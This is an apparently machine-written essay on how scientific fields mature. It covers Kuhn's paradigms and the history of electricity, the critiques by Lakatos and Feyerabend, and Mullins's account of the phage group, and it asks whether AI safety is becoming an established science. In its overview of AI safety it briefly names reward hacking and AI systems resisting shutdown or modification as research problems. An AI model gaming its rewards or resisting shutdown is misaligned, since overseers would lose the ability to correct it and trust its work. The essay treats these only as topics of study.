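# How Young Research Fields Become Established Sciences, and Whether AI Safety Is Becoming One

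## What it means to call a research field immature

Research fields differ in how much their members can take for granted. Chemistry students learn accepted results and methods from textbooks and begin original work where the textbooks stop. Newcomers to a young field may find no textbook, and senior researchers may still be arguing about which questions matter, what to call things and what would count as an answer. Historians, philosophers and sociologists of science have long studied how fields move from such argument to settled practice, and they disagree about what causes the change. The question now applies to AI safety, the research that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, because many of its own researchers call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled its foundations.

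Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend), illustrated the difference in 2021 by comparing alignment with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Complexity theorists can usually place a new paper without looking at the author's name. It may prove a lower bound (that no method can solve a given problem with less than a certain amount of time or memory), prove that one problem is as hard as any in its class, or present a new algorithm. They learn as students what each type of result is for and how it serves the larger aim of defining the classes and telling them apart. Readers of new work on alignment had much less to go on. Shimi's best guess at where a piece belonged came from its author and a few keywords,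 which usually pointed to a school, such as Paul Christiano's line of research or the work on "embedded agency" (reasoning by agents that are part of the world they reason about) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

This is one researcher's impression, and complexity theory is a demanding standard because its results are proofs. Few experimental sciences sort their papers so neatly. Engineering might be a fairer comparison, since engineers often keep several approaches to the same problem in use. Still, the example illustrates a practical difficulty in immature fields, where readers have to learn each author's assumptions before they can judge the work.

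### The basic terms

A research field is a group of researchers who work on related problems, and its boundaries are usually vague. *Estimating the size of fields in biomedical sciences* notes that a field is also a social unit, from which scientists draw many of their friends and professional contacts. Fields can contain smaller fields. Microbiology and immunology, for example, are parts of biomedical science, which is part of biology. A sub-field, which sociologists call a "specialty", has its own problems, methods and community.

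"Discipline" is harder to define. *Validating a novel measure of scientists' disciplinary affiliation* lists five common definitions, the most basic of which defines a discipline by what its members study. The philosopher Karl Popper rejected that definition. In a passage quoted in *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines*, he attributed the divisions between disciplines partly to history and administrative convenience, such as the organisation of teaching and appointments, and partly to the tendency of theories to grow into unified systems. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gives an example that supports Popper in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962, with a postscript of 1969). People had studied heat, light and motion for centuries, but there was no community of physicists until the middle of the nineteenth century,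 when parts of mathematics and of experimental natural philosophy merged. The word "discipline" is most useful for a field that is established in universities, with its own departments, degrees and career path.

AI safety researchers also get the vocabulary they use to discuss their own field from Kuhn's book. He used "paradigm" to mean an achievement that a research community accepts as its model for further work, as Newton's *Opticks* was for the study of light in the eighteenth century. He also used the word more loosely, for the whole set of concepts, methods and standards that a community shares, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two different uses in the book. In the postscript, Kuhn separated the two main senses and proposed the word "exemplar" for the narrower one. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem from which newcomers learn to recognise and solve others, like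 the problems at the end of a chapter in a physics textbook.

Normal science is research that takes a paradigm for granted and solves the puzzles it raises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, someone doing a crossword expects to have a reasonable chance of finishing it, knows roughly what methods will work, and thinks success depends mainly on skill. Scientists in a settled field approach most of their problems the same way, which is why they can accumulate solutions.

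A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers share no common model and keep arguing about fundamentals. A school is a group within a field that has its own starting assumptions and favoured phenomena and competes with other groups. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton. Some writers held that light consisted of particles that bodies gave off, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the eye itself sent something out. Each writer felt they had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and could choose more or less freely which observations to explain. Kuhn insisted that these writers were scientists and that Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all the schools.

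By 1969 Kuhn thought the term "pre-paradigm" was slightly misleading, because he now held that each early school has its own paradigm. In his revised view, the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. Researchers can use the later kind to identify challenging puzzles and find clues to their solutions, and capable researchers can be sure of succeeding. He also stressed that a paradigm belongs first to a group of people, typically about a hundred researchers, and only then to a subject. A large young field may therefore contain schools whose internal work is quite orderly, so anyone who calls the field immature needs to say which community they mean.

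### Four meanings of "mature"

People who call a field mature may mean that its researchers agree on theory, accepting the same account of what they are studying and how it works. They may instead mean agreement on problems and methods, which requires only that researchers recognise the same open questions and the same ways of investigating them. A sociologist or a university administrator is more likely to look for institutions, such as journals, societies, courses and permanent posts. An outsider who has to act on a field's advice will care most about reliable results, which hold up when other people repeat or build on them.

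Some classifications of research fields treat these four as going together. *Improving the quality of publications*, a statement on research in pharmacy practice, summarises an influential one that the education scholars Anthony Biglan and Tony Becher developed partly from Kuhn's ideas. This classification separates fields with established paradigms, such as physics and chemistry, where researchers largely agree about theory, methods and problems, from the humanities and social sciences, where they agree much less about all of these.

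The history of chemistry, one of the classification's own model cases, shows that a field can have some of these features without the others. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared several working rules that they had adopted because of John Dalton's atomic theory. Under the rule of constant proportion, a compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight. Water, for example, has about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, whatever its source. Under the rule of multiple proportion, when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in small whole-number ratios. A gram of carbon combines with about 1.33 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and about 2.67 grams, twice as much, in carbon dioxide. A chemist could apply these rules to a new substance, and a colleague could check the answer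 with a balance. Yet chemists who relied on the rules every day disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. They had common methods, trustworthy results and journals to publish them in, but they did not agree on the theory behind the rules. Kuhn's explanation was that a community needs to agree only on what its work requires, and nobody had to settle whether atoms existed in order to weigh compounds.

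Institutions are an uncertain guide to maturity for a different reason. Kuhn observed that specialised journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum had usually appeared when a group first accepted a single paradigm. He excluded fields like medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need. He also thought the pattern had become less dependable by the time he wrote, because these institutions had become prestigious in themselves. A new journal may therefore reflect a field's ambitions, or its funders' hopes, as much as any agreement among its researchers.

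### AI safety in brief

*Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini, 2025), a review of approaches to AI safety, describes it as "an interdisciplinary field focused on mitigating the harms caused by AI systems". The field's exact boundary is disputed; *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), for example, opposes the common habit of reserving the name mainly for work on catastrophic harms from future systems. The field's starting date depends on what one counts. A community began to form in the early 2000s around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 popularised the thought experiment of a powerful machine that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) says such concerns became prominent from the mid-2000s. Larger-scale technical research came later. *Mind the Gap! Pathways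 Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats as central *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that turned philosophical worries into five research problems for machine learning. These were harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted), oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also dates the field's formalisation to the mid-2010s.

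AI safety research is varied. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides technical research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that are trustworthy by design, and controlling systems after their release through monitoring and intervention. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems more capable than the people who built them. Interpretability researchers try to make complex models comprehensible, and those in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Researchers working on corrigibility, which D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini also describe, try to ensure that powerful systems will not resist shutdown or modification. Some of this research is philosophical or mathematical, and some consists of experiments on existing models.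 *Studying People to Study AI* records that the field has widened to include the technical side of AI governance and the safety of the larger systems in which people use AI.

AI safety has plenty of institutions, but many of them would be unfamiliar to a chemist. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that companies and non-profits do a growing share of the research. Many researchers post their findings first on web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, because they think conferences and journals move too slowly. Newcomers often enter through training programmes such as MATS, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* also lists career advice, forecasting and prize competitions among the activities that hold the community together. An observer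 who looked only for university departments and specialist journals would underestimate how organised the field is. The growth in MATS applications is evidence of interest and money, but it doesn't show whether researchers agree with one another or whether their findings are reliable.

The word "pre-paradigmatic" needs the same care, because researchers use it to make different claims. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation by a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason), applies the term to alignment in general because researchers have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. It also says they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. The group accordingly frames much of its own work as a search for definitions. Other researchers use the word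 to make a stronger claim, that the field has no accepted description of the alignment problem at all. A field in that condition would need a different remedy from one whose researchers agree on the problems but lack the tools to solve them.

There are four competing views of how fields mature, and each implies a different remedy for immaturity. Kuhn argued that a convincing achievement ends the rivalry between schools and gives everyone a model to work from. Some sociologists put the organised group first, arguing that a field needs people who recruit students, secure posts and keep one another informed before its ideas can win general acceptance. A third view gives priority to instruments and agreed measurements, because researchers who cannot trust one another's observations cannot settle their theoretical disputes. The fourth is that fields mature by dividing into specialties that can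 work together, without ever adopting one shared theory.

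## Kuhn's view: a convincing achievement ends the rivalry of schools

In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn described how a field becomes a science. In his account, researchers at first collect facts with little to guide them and form schools that interpret the facts differently. The schools argue until one produces work so successful that most of the next generation adopts it as a model. Debate about fundamentals then largely stops, and research becomes narrower and more productive. Kuhn's most detailed example is eighteenth-century research on electricity.

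### How schools form

Someone with a theory of heat knows which measurements would bear on it. Without a theory, all the facts about warm things seem equally relevant, and people record whatever is easiest to observe. They add what they can learn from crafts such as medicine, metallurgy and calendar-making, which is one reason technology has often been important to new sciences. Kuhn's example was the "natural histories" of the seventeenth century, catalogues of observations on subjects such as heat, colour, wind and mining in the style of Francis Bacon. Readers could not tell which entries were worth pursuing. The catalogues of heat listed the warming that follows when hot and cold substances mix, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which stayed too complicated for theory for a long time, and some effects that later scientists could not confirm.

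The compilers also left out details that later mattered. Early writers on electricity knew that a rubbed glass rod attracts bits of chaff, but almost none mentioned that the chaff then bounces off. They thought the bounce was mechanical, so they had no reason to record what later electricians recognised as electrical repulsion.

Kuhn concluded that nobody can interpret a collection of facts without some prior belief about what the world contains and how to investigate it. If the facts don't supply that belief, people take it from a general philosophy, from another science or from the accidents of their own careers. Different people bring different beliefs, and schools form around those beliefs. Kuhn found this unsurprising, but he wanted to explain why these early disagreements largely disappear in the sciences, apparently for good.

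According to Kuhn, the rivalry between schools ends when an achievement appears that is unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. The achievement has to seem better than its competitors, but it never explains all the relevant facts. At first its success is largely a promise, based on a few incomplete examples that researchers set out to extend. Kuhn compared it to a judicial decision in common law, which later courts make more precise as they apply it to new circumstances.

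### The electricians

In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Although the experimenters read one another's work, and nearly all started from some version of the view that nature consists of particles in motion, their theories had little more than a family resemblance. Kuhn sorts the theories into three groups.

One group followed seventeenth-century practice and treated attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as the basic phenomena. Its members attributed repulsion to some kind of mechanical rebound. Stephen Gray had recently discovered conduction, the passage of electricity through certain materials, but they put off any serious work on it for as long as they could.

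A second, remarkably small group considered attraction and repulsion equally basic and adjusted its theories to suit. Like the first group, it could explain only the simplest cases of conduction.

The third group began with conduction. Its members described electricity as a "fluid" that could run through conductors, while other electricians thought of it as an "effluvium", a vapour-like emission from non-conductors such as glass. The fluid theory explained conduction, but its supporters struggled to reconcile it with many of the known attractions and repulsions.

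The fluid theory, unlike the others, suggested that it might be possible to bottle electricity. Several electricians tried, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently developed the Leyden jar. Early versions were glass vessels that held water, with a wire running in through the neck. A person who charged the jar from an electrical machine, then held it in one hand and touched the wire with the other, received a violent shock. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring nature casually would have found the device.

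The jar puzzled even people who believed electricity was a fluid. Electricians normally placed a body on an insulating support before charging it, so that the electricity would not escape into the ground. But the jar took a strong charge only when someone held it or otherwise connected its outer surface to the ground.

Benjamin Franklin worked on this problem almost from the beginning of his electrical research. He proposed that every body normally contains a certain amount of a single electrical fluid. A body with more than this amount is positively charged, and one with less is negatively charged. Glass does not let the fluid through, but the fluid on one side can still repel the fluid on the other. When a machine forces extra fluid into the jar, this repulsion drives an equal amount off the outer surface, through the experimenter's hand and into the ground. An insulated jar charges poorly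 because the fluid on the outside has nowhere to go.

On this theory, a charged jar contains no more fluid in total than an uncharged one. It has a surplus on the inside and an equal shortage on the outside, and the glass keeps them apart. When a wire or a person connects the two surfaces, fluid flows from the inside to the outside and restores the balance. A person who makes the connection feels a shock. Franklin showed that the two sides were in opposite states by hanging a small cork on a silk thread between a wire from the inside of the jar and a wire from the outside. The cork swung back and forth between the wires until the jar had discharged.

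According to Kuhn, this explanation was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. Franklin and his immediate successors could account for nearly all the known effects, including conduction, attraction and most repulsion, with about equal ease. The exception was the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Two positively charged bodies should repel each other because each has surplus fluid and the fluid repels itself. Two negatively charged bodies have too little fluid, so the theory did not explain why they repel each other. The physicist Franz Aepinus suggested in 1759 that ordinary matter without its fluid also repels itself, which was hard to reconcile with gravity. Electricians adopted Franklin's approach before this problem was solved.

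### After the rivalry ends

A shared model helped electricians judge which experiments were worth doing and which concerned side effects or were too complicated to be informative. For example, experimenters before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had measured electrical forces with ordinary balances and found no simple or consistent pattern. In the 1780s, Coulomb found the law relating electrical force to distance by building special apparatus to measure the force between very small charged bodies. He knew to measure this force because electricians had come to believe that each particle of electrical fluid acts on every other at a distance, and a force between particles was the only one he could safely expect to depend on distance in a simple way.

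Kuhn placed the change between 1740 and 1780. Electricians had learned much since the sixteenth century, but in the fifty years after 1740 they added few new kinds of phenomena to their lists. Even so, he thought the late eighteenth-century writings of Henry Cavendish, Coulomb and Alessandro Volta differed more from those of Gray, or even Franklin, than Gray's and Franklin's did from sixteenth-century writings. If he was right, the field did not mature by accumulating facts. But he was judging how much the texts differ, and another historian might disagree.

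The end of the rivalry also changes who belongs to the field. Some members of the older schools convert to the successful one, most newcomers join it, and the profession ignores anyone who holds out. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential electrician on the European continent in the mid-eighteenth century, but Franklin reported that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one disciple. The remaining researchers can rely on textbooks for the justification of basic concepts, so they write short articles for one another. Franklin had written a book for anyone interested in the subject, but before the end of the century electrical research had become too technical for general readers.

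This agreement did not require the theory to be true. Physicists later gave up Franklin's single fluid, but his successors made faster progress with it than their predecessors had made with several theories at once. Kuhn quoted Bacon's maxim that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Sharing a definite theory helps researchers discover where it fails, because without one they may not agree on what would count as a failure.

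Kuhn thought the history of electricity was typical. He suggested that similar disagreements had marked the study of motion before Aristotle, heat before Joseph Black, chemistry before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave, and geology before James Hutton. He admitted that he had simplified by attaching a single name to a long episode. He left open which parts of social science, if any, had yet acquired a paradigm.

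He also recognised exceptions. Mathematics and astronomy had their first firm paradigms in prehistory, too early for anyone to trace the change. Biochemistry and similar fields arose when researchers divided and recombined specialties that were already mature. Such a field can take over accepted methods from the older specialties, so it need not begin with a period of rival schools. Kuhn wrote more about specialisation in his later work.

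Kuhn's exception for medicine, technology and law concerns only the link between a first paradigm and new institutions. People will found a medical school because patients need doctors, whether or not the doctors agree on a theory of disease. AI safety may partly fit both exceptions, since it takes many of its methods from machine learning and exists to prevent harm. To the extent that they apply, the lack of an achievement like Franklin's would be weaker evidence that the field is immature, and new journals and institutes would be weaker evidence that it is maturing.

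### The revision of 1969

The word "paradigm" caused trouble even before Kuhn's book appeared. Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms* quotes a letter of June 1961 in which James Conant, the former president of Harvard who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science, warned Kuhn about the word. Conant feared that critics would dismiss him as a man who used it as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything".

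The philosopher Margaret Masterman made the most useful criticism of the word "paradigm" in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Imre Lakatos and Alan Musgrave. She was the sympathetic reader whose count of the word's meanings Kuhn later cited, though she had listed twenty-one and he remembered twenty-two. The meanings range from a whole way of seeing the world to a single piece of apparatus. She sorted them into three groups: beliefs about reality, habits that a scientific community shares, and concrete devices for solving puzzles. Kuhn's philosophical critics had concentrated on the beliefs. Masterman thought the devices were fundamental, because researchers in a new science often have a working technique before they have a theory.

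Kuhn agreed that his treatment of the word had been badly confused. In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn gave the name "disciplinary matrix" to everything that the members of a specialist group share and that allows them to communicate easily and judge work alike. He described four kinds of component, without claiming that the list was complete:

- Symbolic generalisations are formulas or laws that members use without question, such as Ohm's law relating electric current to voltage and resistance.
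- Models can be beliefs about what exists, such as the belief that heat is the motion of a body's parts. They can also be working comparisons, such as treating an electric circuit as a system of flowing water.
- Values include accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Members may share a value and still apply it differently.
- Exemplars are the concrete solved problems from which students learn.

Kuhn considered exemplars the most novel and least understood part of his book, and he explained them with an example from mechanics. Every student of physics learns Newton's second law, f = ma, which states that the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. Before students can use the law, they have to identify the force and the acceleration in the situation in front of them. For a falling body the force is its weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If s is the distance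 it has fallen and t is the time, the law becomes

mg = m(d²s/dt²).

For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, only part of the weight acts along the path of the swing, and it pulls the bob back towards the middle. The law then becomes

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²).

Physicists share few rules for getting from f = ma to equations like these. Students often understand a chapter well but cannot do the problems at the end. The difficulty usually goes away when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved.

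Scientists extend their knowledge in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he learned to see a simple pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then worked out the motion of a solid pendulum by imagining it as a collection of Galileo's simple ones. Daniel Bernoulli later calculated the speed of a jet of water flowing out of a tank by treating the flow like Huygens's pendulum. An achievement can therefore guide later research even when nobody has a complete theory or an explicit set of rules.

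In the Postscript, Kuhn also conceded that the early schools have paradigms. He had partly conceded this in the 1962 preface, where he wrote that "something much like a paradigm" guided each early school and that his distinction between the periods before and after a paradigm was too schematic. He maintained that the Postscript's new wording did not change his description of how fields mature.

The concession weakens the explanation. If every school has a paradigm, having one cannot explain why the rivalry ends. The explanation has to rest on the quality of the winning paradigm, and contemporaries may find that quality hard to recognise. Masterman had noticed a related difficulty. If a paradigm is by definition an established achievement, researchers in a new science cannot know that they are following one, because nothing is established yet. She proposed looking for the original trick or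 technique, and the insight that it applies to the subject.

Masterman also thought that Kuhn had confused two kinds of immature field. In one kind, researchers have no paradigm, and their work is hard to distinguish from philosophy. In the other, they have too many. Each technique allows orderly progress in a small area, but that area is narrower than the subject researchers set out to understand. Definitions conflict between areas, and the argument over fundamentals continues. She put the psychological, social and information sciences of her day in this second group. She expected such a period to end when someone found a deeper, though cruder, paradigm that displaced or absorbed the others. Kuhn called her remarks on this problem "very telling".

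Masterman also warned that researchers can begin to copy one another's technique before anyone has properly examined whether it suits the subject. She saw this happening in the newer sciences, especially where computers made the work seem rigorous. Such work looks like normal science while it lasts. She hoped it would eventually collapse for lack of results, but she had no test to identify it early.

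### Whether one approach ever wins outright

Lakatos objected to the idea that a mature science has a single paradigm. He described science as a competition between "research programmes", each a series of theories that share core assumptions. Researchers protect the core by changing the auxiliary hypotheses around it. A programme is progressive while its new versions successfully predict new facts, and it degenerates when its supporters can only patch it to fit facts that others have found. Lakatos called Kuhn's normal science "nothing but a research programme that has achieved monopoly". He thought complete monopolies had been rare and short, and that science was better off without them.

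Lakatos's main case was Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which dominated its field from 1913 to the mid-1920s. Physicists made very fast progress with it although its foundations were inconsistent, but later they had to rely on patches. For example, when Bohr's formula for the light emitted by two-atom molecules turned out to be wrong, his followers replaced the term m² with m(m+1), which fitted the data but had no independent justification. Wave mechanics, which grew out of a paper that Louis de Broglie published in 1924, soon explained what Bohr's theory had explained and solved problems that it could not. Lakatos considered it a coincidence that de Broglie's paper came when Bohr's programme was in trouble, and saw no reason why scientists should wait for such trouble before developing a rival.

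Lakatos also pointed out that a good programme can look unpromising for a long time. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind a rival approach for decades. It moved ahead only in 1905, when it was used to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Lakatos concluded that researchers should protect a young programme from a powerful competitor for a while. If a community ends its debates early, it may lose a theory it will later need.

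Kuhn replied that the disagreement was mostly about strategy. Popper and his allies wanted scientists to criticise their theories and invent alternatives at all times. Kuhn wanted scientists in a mature field to do this only when ordinary research had run into serious trouble, because he thought detailed work within one framework was the best way to find the trouble. He also observed that Lakatos had given no rule for telling, at the time, whether a programme was progressing or degenerating. Lakatos therefore relied on the judgement of trained scientists, as Kuhn did. Kuhn even saw an advantage in scientists judging differently, because a group spreads its risk when some members stay with an old theory while others take up a new one.

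Other critics cited the theory of matter, which people had debated from the ancient Greeks to the twentieth century without agreeing. Kuhn answered that until about 1920 no single scientific community had been responsible for that subject. This could make his theory impossible to refute, since a defender could always claim that the sides in a lasting dispute belonged to different communities. Kuhn avoided the problem by insisting that historians first identify communities from evidence such as conferences, correspondence and citations, and only then ask what their members agree on. He had not worked that way in 1962, when he mostly treated subjects such as electricity and heat as if each had its own community.

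Historical details in Kuhn's own notes and later replies show that the history of electricity is less tidy than his original chapter suggests. Some of the detail in his division of the electricians into three groups came from an unpublished paper by his student John Heilbron, a historian of science who also helped him prepare the final text of the book. In the preface, Kuhn listed Heilbron among four readers whose reservations had helped him, and added that he had some reason to doubt that any of them approved of the whole. He did not record what Heilbron's reservations were.

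In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians remained divided for many years. According to Kuhn, they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, so both sides could go on using what Franklin had taught them. In his reply to his critics, he added that French electricians formed a school in the first decades of the nineteenth century that included almost none of their British colleagues. Rival schools had reappeared in Kuhn's own example within a few decades of the supposed consensus. Franklin's achievement seems to have given electricians common problems and ways of working, but not lasting agreement on what electricity was. After Franklin, electricians also gained far more sensitive detectors of charge and the first reliable ways of measuring it. Kuhn treated these as consequences of the shared model, but the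 timing alone cannot show how much of the field's progress came from the model and how much from the instruments.

### Puzzle-solving and successful prediction

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who had discussed these ideas with Kuhn at Berkeley, worried about their effect on younger fields. Several social scientists had told him they now knew how to turn their subject into a science. They would restrict criticism, reduce the number of general theories to one and make students work within it. Feyerabend complained that he could not tell whether Kuhn was describing what scientists do or recommending it.

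Feyerabend also denied that solving puzzles within an accepted framework sets science apart, since professional safebreakers do the same. A safebreaker takes the known types of safe for granted, works out the peculiarities of the one in front of him and designs special tools for the job. If he fails, his colleagues blame him, not the theory of safes. Feyerabend thought Kuhn could not exclude organised crime from science because Kuhn had never discussed what science is for. He also offered neurophysiology as a counterexample to the claim that mature research needs settled foundations. He argued that neurophysiologists kept their basic concepts open and discussed them even in very specific studies, with no sign that this slowed them down.

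Kuhn answered that his account was both a description and a recommendation, because a theory of why science succeeds implies how scientists should behave if they want it to keep succeeding. To exclude the safebreakers, he restricted his claim to fields that try to explain some range of natural phenomena in detail, and gave four conditions for maturity. First, researchers must make concrete predictions. Second, the predictions must succeed consistently for some interesting class of phenomena. Third, the methods of prediction must rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them. Fourth, improving the methods must be difficult enough to demand great talent. Ancient astronomers met the second condition, because they could always predict the positions of the planets within known limits of error. Astrologers of the same period could not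 say in advance which of their predictions would come true, apart from a few cases such as the tides.

These conditions exclude the safebreaker, but they also change the emphasis of Kuhn's account, because a field now needs a theory that predicts successfully as well as agreement and skilful puzzle-solving. Kuhn acknowledged that his conditions described a good scientific theory. His account therefore helps researchers recognise maturity but gives them very little help in reaching it.

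He accepted this and said he had no method for turning an immature field into a science. He said the social scientists Feyerabend had met were "badly misconstruing" him if they thought they could legislate agreement on fundamentals and then turn to puzzles. His advice to stop arguing about foundations applied only after a field had a theory good enough to guide detailed research. Until then, he thought, the best available strategy was constant criticism and repeated attempts at a fresh start, which Popper recommended for all of science. He expected other fields to mature as electricity had, and thought the change "well worth waiting and struggling to attain", but he did not believe any rule of method could bring it about.

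## The view that organised groups build fields

Several sociologists who wrote soon after Kuhn studied things that people can arrange on purpose, such as jobs, courses, meetings and shared materials. They began by observing that good ideas often lead nowhere. A discovery becomes the basis of a field only if other people take it up, teach it and find posts for their students, who can then train students of their own. If nobody does this, historians later call the discoverer a forerunner.

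### Careers and conversation

Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins made this argument about experimental psychology in *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966). By the mid-nineteenth century, scholars in Germany, France and Britain were studying perception and the mind and could read one another's work. But sustained growth began only in Germany, in the 1870s, and American psychologists learned the subject there.

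Ben-David and Collins looked for the explanation in the academic job market. Physiology was highly respected in German universities, but fairly young professors held most of its chairs, so few would soon fall vacant. Philosophy had more openings but less prestige. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in physiology, took a chair of philosophy at Zurich in 1874 and another at Leipzig a year later. He applied physiologists' laboratory methods to philosophers' questions about the mind, and students came to Leipzig from many countries to learn how.

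The two sociologists called this "role hybridization". Someone who moves to a less prestigious subject to get a post has a reason to bring along the methods that gave the old subject its standing. This creates a new kind of job that students can aim for. In Britain, Francis Galton did original work on mental differences, but he lived on a private income and had no post to pass on. French scholars could take up psychology without leaving their existing careers, so they had little reason to found a separate discipline.

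On this account, the ideas were available in several countries, and career prospects determined where they grew. The comparison is better evidence than a single success story because it includes countries where the field did not grow. Still, the countries differed in many other ways, and historians have disputed parts of the account. Although Wundt founded psychology as a separate profession, he argued in 1913 that psychologists should stay in philosophy departments.

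The sociologist Diana Crane was more interested in communication than in jobs. The title of her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) is a phrase that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had revived to describe informal groups of leading researchers who exchange news before publishing it. Crane studied mathematicians working on finite groups and sociologists researching how farmers adopt new techniques. In both fields she found many small teams, most of them gathered around one or two very productive people. These leaders kept in touch, so a result from one team could reach the others. Crane thought this contact explained why research areas grow faster as they gain members, until the good problems begin to run out. Her findings also imply that a few people may hold together a field of several hundred.

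### The phage group

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) followed one group as it grew from a few scattered individuals into a recognised specialty. Its members studied bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria, and helped to create molecular biology.

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, began studying phages at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the late 1930s because he wanted to study reproduction at its most basic level. A colleague showed him how simple the experiments could be. If an experimenter mixes a few phages into a layer of growing bacteria, each phage multiplies, kills the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot, or plaque, visible without a microscope. Counting the plaques gives the number of viruses. One infecting particle produces about 200 more in half an hour. *Max Ludwig Henning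 Delbrück*, a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, describes the group's basic aim as explaining this process and the nature of the gene.

Mullins looked at four kinds of tie between scientists: serious discussion of current research, joint papers, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. He argued that a group passes through four stages as these ties multiply. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey 2012) quotes his descriptions of them. In the first stage, the "paradigm group", two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in a similar way but may never have met. Biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers were at this stage when they were all studying the structure and function of large biological molecules but had no particular contact with each other.

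The next stage is the "network", in which pairs and trios begin to work together and recruit others. In 1940 Delbrück became a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology. At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was working on phages in New York. They spent the summer of 1941 doing experiments together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island.

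Luria and Delbrück's best-known experiment tested how bacteria become resistant to a phage. Contact with the phage might cause a small proportion of them to adapt, or a few might already be resistant because of a random mutation. Nobody could tell directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the phage. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and then exposing them all. If contact caused the resistance, the cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, apart from chance variation. If mutation caused it, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves many resistant descendants and a late one leaves few. Two weeks after Luria wrote to him about the idea, Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory. The numbers varied widely, as expected if mutation was the cause. The National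 Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) describes their 1943 paper as the first real evidence that bacteria inherit their characteristics through genes, as higher organisms do. That year they also drew in Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis.

Such results were still hard to build on, because most phage researchers worked with viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made it difficult to compare findings between laboratories. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the "phage treaty", an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

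Delbrück also lacked students. Vanderbilt had given him none in biology, and according to Mullins he realised in the early 1940s that the usual methods would not bring him enough recruits in time to keep up the momentum of his work with Luria. He therefore started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945, which ran every year for 26 years. Applicants to the first course took a test to show that they could multiply and divide large numbers and knew some calculus. More than 400 people eventually took the course, including established physicists such as Leo Szilard. Of about 130 who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, although some of them would presumably have done so without it.

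By this time the group was entering the stage Mullins called the "cluster". Members of a cluster know they belong to a group, outsiders have a name for it, and students gather around its leaders at one or a few institutions. Delbrück accepted a chair of biology at Caltech in December 1946. Only eight people came to his first phage meeting, in 1947. By 1950 the meetings had moved to Cold Spring Harbor, where they continued every year until 1981 and attracted hundreds. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology up to 1953.

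A cluster becomes a "specialty" when it regularly trains people for jobs that institutions recognise as part of the subject. Its students find posts elsewhere and the original group disperses. Visitors from the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the universities of Geneva and Copenhagen, for example, worked with Delbrück at Caltech from the late 1940s. Mullins thought a successful group loses much of its community spirit at this point, because its members no longer all know one another.

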